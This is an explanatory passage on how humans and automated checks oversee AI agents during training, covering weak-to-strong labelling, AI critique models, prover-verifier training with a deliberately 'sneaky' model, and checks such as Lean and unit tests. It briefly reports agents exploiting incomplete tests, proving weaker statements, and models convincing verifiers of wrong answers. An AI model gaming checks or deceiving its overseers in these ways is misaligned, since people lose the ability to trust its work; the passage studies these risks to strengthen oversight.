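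People can reward good behavior without knowing why it is good, as long as the benefit shows in the result before they judge it. For example, they could reward an agent for wiggling an Ethernet connector without understanding why wiggling works, because they could see that the plug went in. But a security hole may cause no trouble for years, so people who judge code by its results may approve it before the harm appears.

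An agent might still learn more than its labels contain by working out what the labellers were aiming at. Leike described experiments at OpenAI in which a large language model learned from labels produced by a smaller one, which stood in for the human labeller. The larger model often did considerably better than the smaller one on ordinary language tasks, but hardly any better when it had to learn which of two answers was preferable, the task most like human feedback. He took this as some evidence that training on human feedback will stop working well once models know much more than their labellers, though he noted that people are not simply small models. The experiments used models from the time of GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

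### AI assistance for labellers

Another AI system can point out things that labellers miss. In another experiment that Leike described, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI trained a model to find and explain them. It missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. People then judged whether programs were correct without being able to run them, and some of these people were shown the model's criticisms. Those who saw the criticisms were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

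Researchers can also train the agent to make its work easier to check. Leike described doing this with three models and school-level maths problems. An "honest" model tried to solve each problem and convince a small model that its answer was right. A "sneaky" model tried to convince the small model of a wrong answer, and the small model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the honest model's work more accurately and quickly. When OpenAI instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at checking its work. However, the easily checked model solved fewer problems than it could have.

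More recently, annotators in a study by Rosset and colleagues corrected some clear oversights after seeing an automated judge's reasons, but their agreement with each other barely increased. These studies suggest that assistance can help people notice specific mistakes, but not that it reliably makes their judgments correct.

Assistance also makes labellers depend on what the assistant flags. Suppose a labeller working alone catches 50% of bugs and an assistant catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent and the labeller keeps searching as before, together they miss 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of bugs. If the labeller checks only what the assistant flags, they miss at least 30%. Labellers may start doing this without noticing, because the assistant will usually have found the problem first.

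The remaining bugs may also be the worst ones to train on. If the agent and the assistant are versions of the same model, they may have the same blind spots, and training will reward the agent for mistakes that neither the assistant nor the labeller can see. As a safeguard, Leike suggests deliberately adding a flaw to an agent's work and seeing whether the labeller and assistant find it. Because engineers know what the flaw is, they can run this test even where they can't judge the original work, though it is hard to invent flaws that resemble an agent's real mistakes.

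### Checks that don't need a labeller

For some tasks, engineers can train an agent without human judgments of its work. They can run a program against tests or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from early 2025, learned from correct final answers and programming tests, without people judging its reasoning.

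These checks don't get tired, and an agent can't flatter them. They can also detect some merit that people miss. For example, Lean will accept a valid proof even if it uses an idea that no mathematician would have rewarded when the proof was half finished.

People still decide what to check, and an agent can exploit whatever they leave out, as Wen and colleagues' models did when only two simple tests counted. A proof checker is harder to exploit, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the person who wrote the statement left out a condition, the agent may prove something easier than the theorem they had in mind.

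Robots and computer-use agents rely on people more directly. Amin and colleagues had human raters judge whether a robot had folded laundry properly, and Xu and colleagues had operators mark each attempt as a success or failure. HIL-SERL automated this judgment with a classifier, but trained the classifier on human demonstrations. Sumyk and Kosovan used an AI evaluator, and needed trusted labels to measure how often it was wrong.

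People also judge whether an agent's side effects are acceptable, whether it should have asked permission and whether a request was worth carrying out. Sometimes they can't wait to see the result. Leike's example is whether an agent's actions would harm somebody, which no one should test by letting the agent act.
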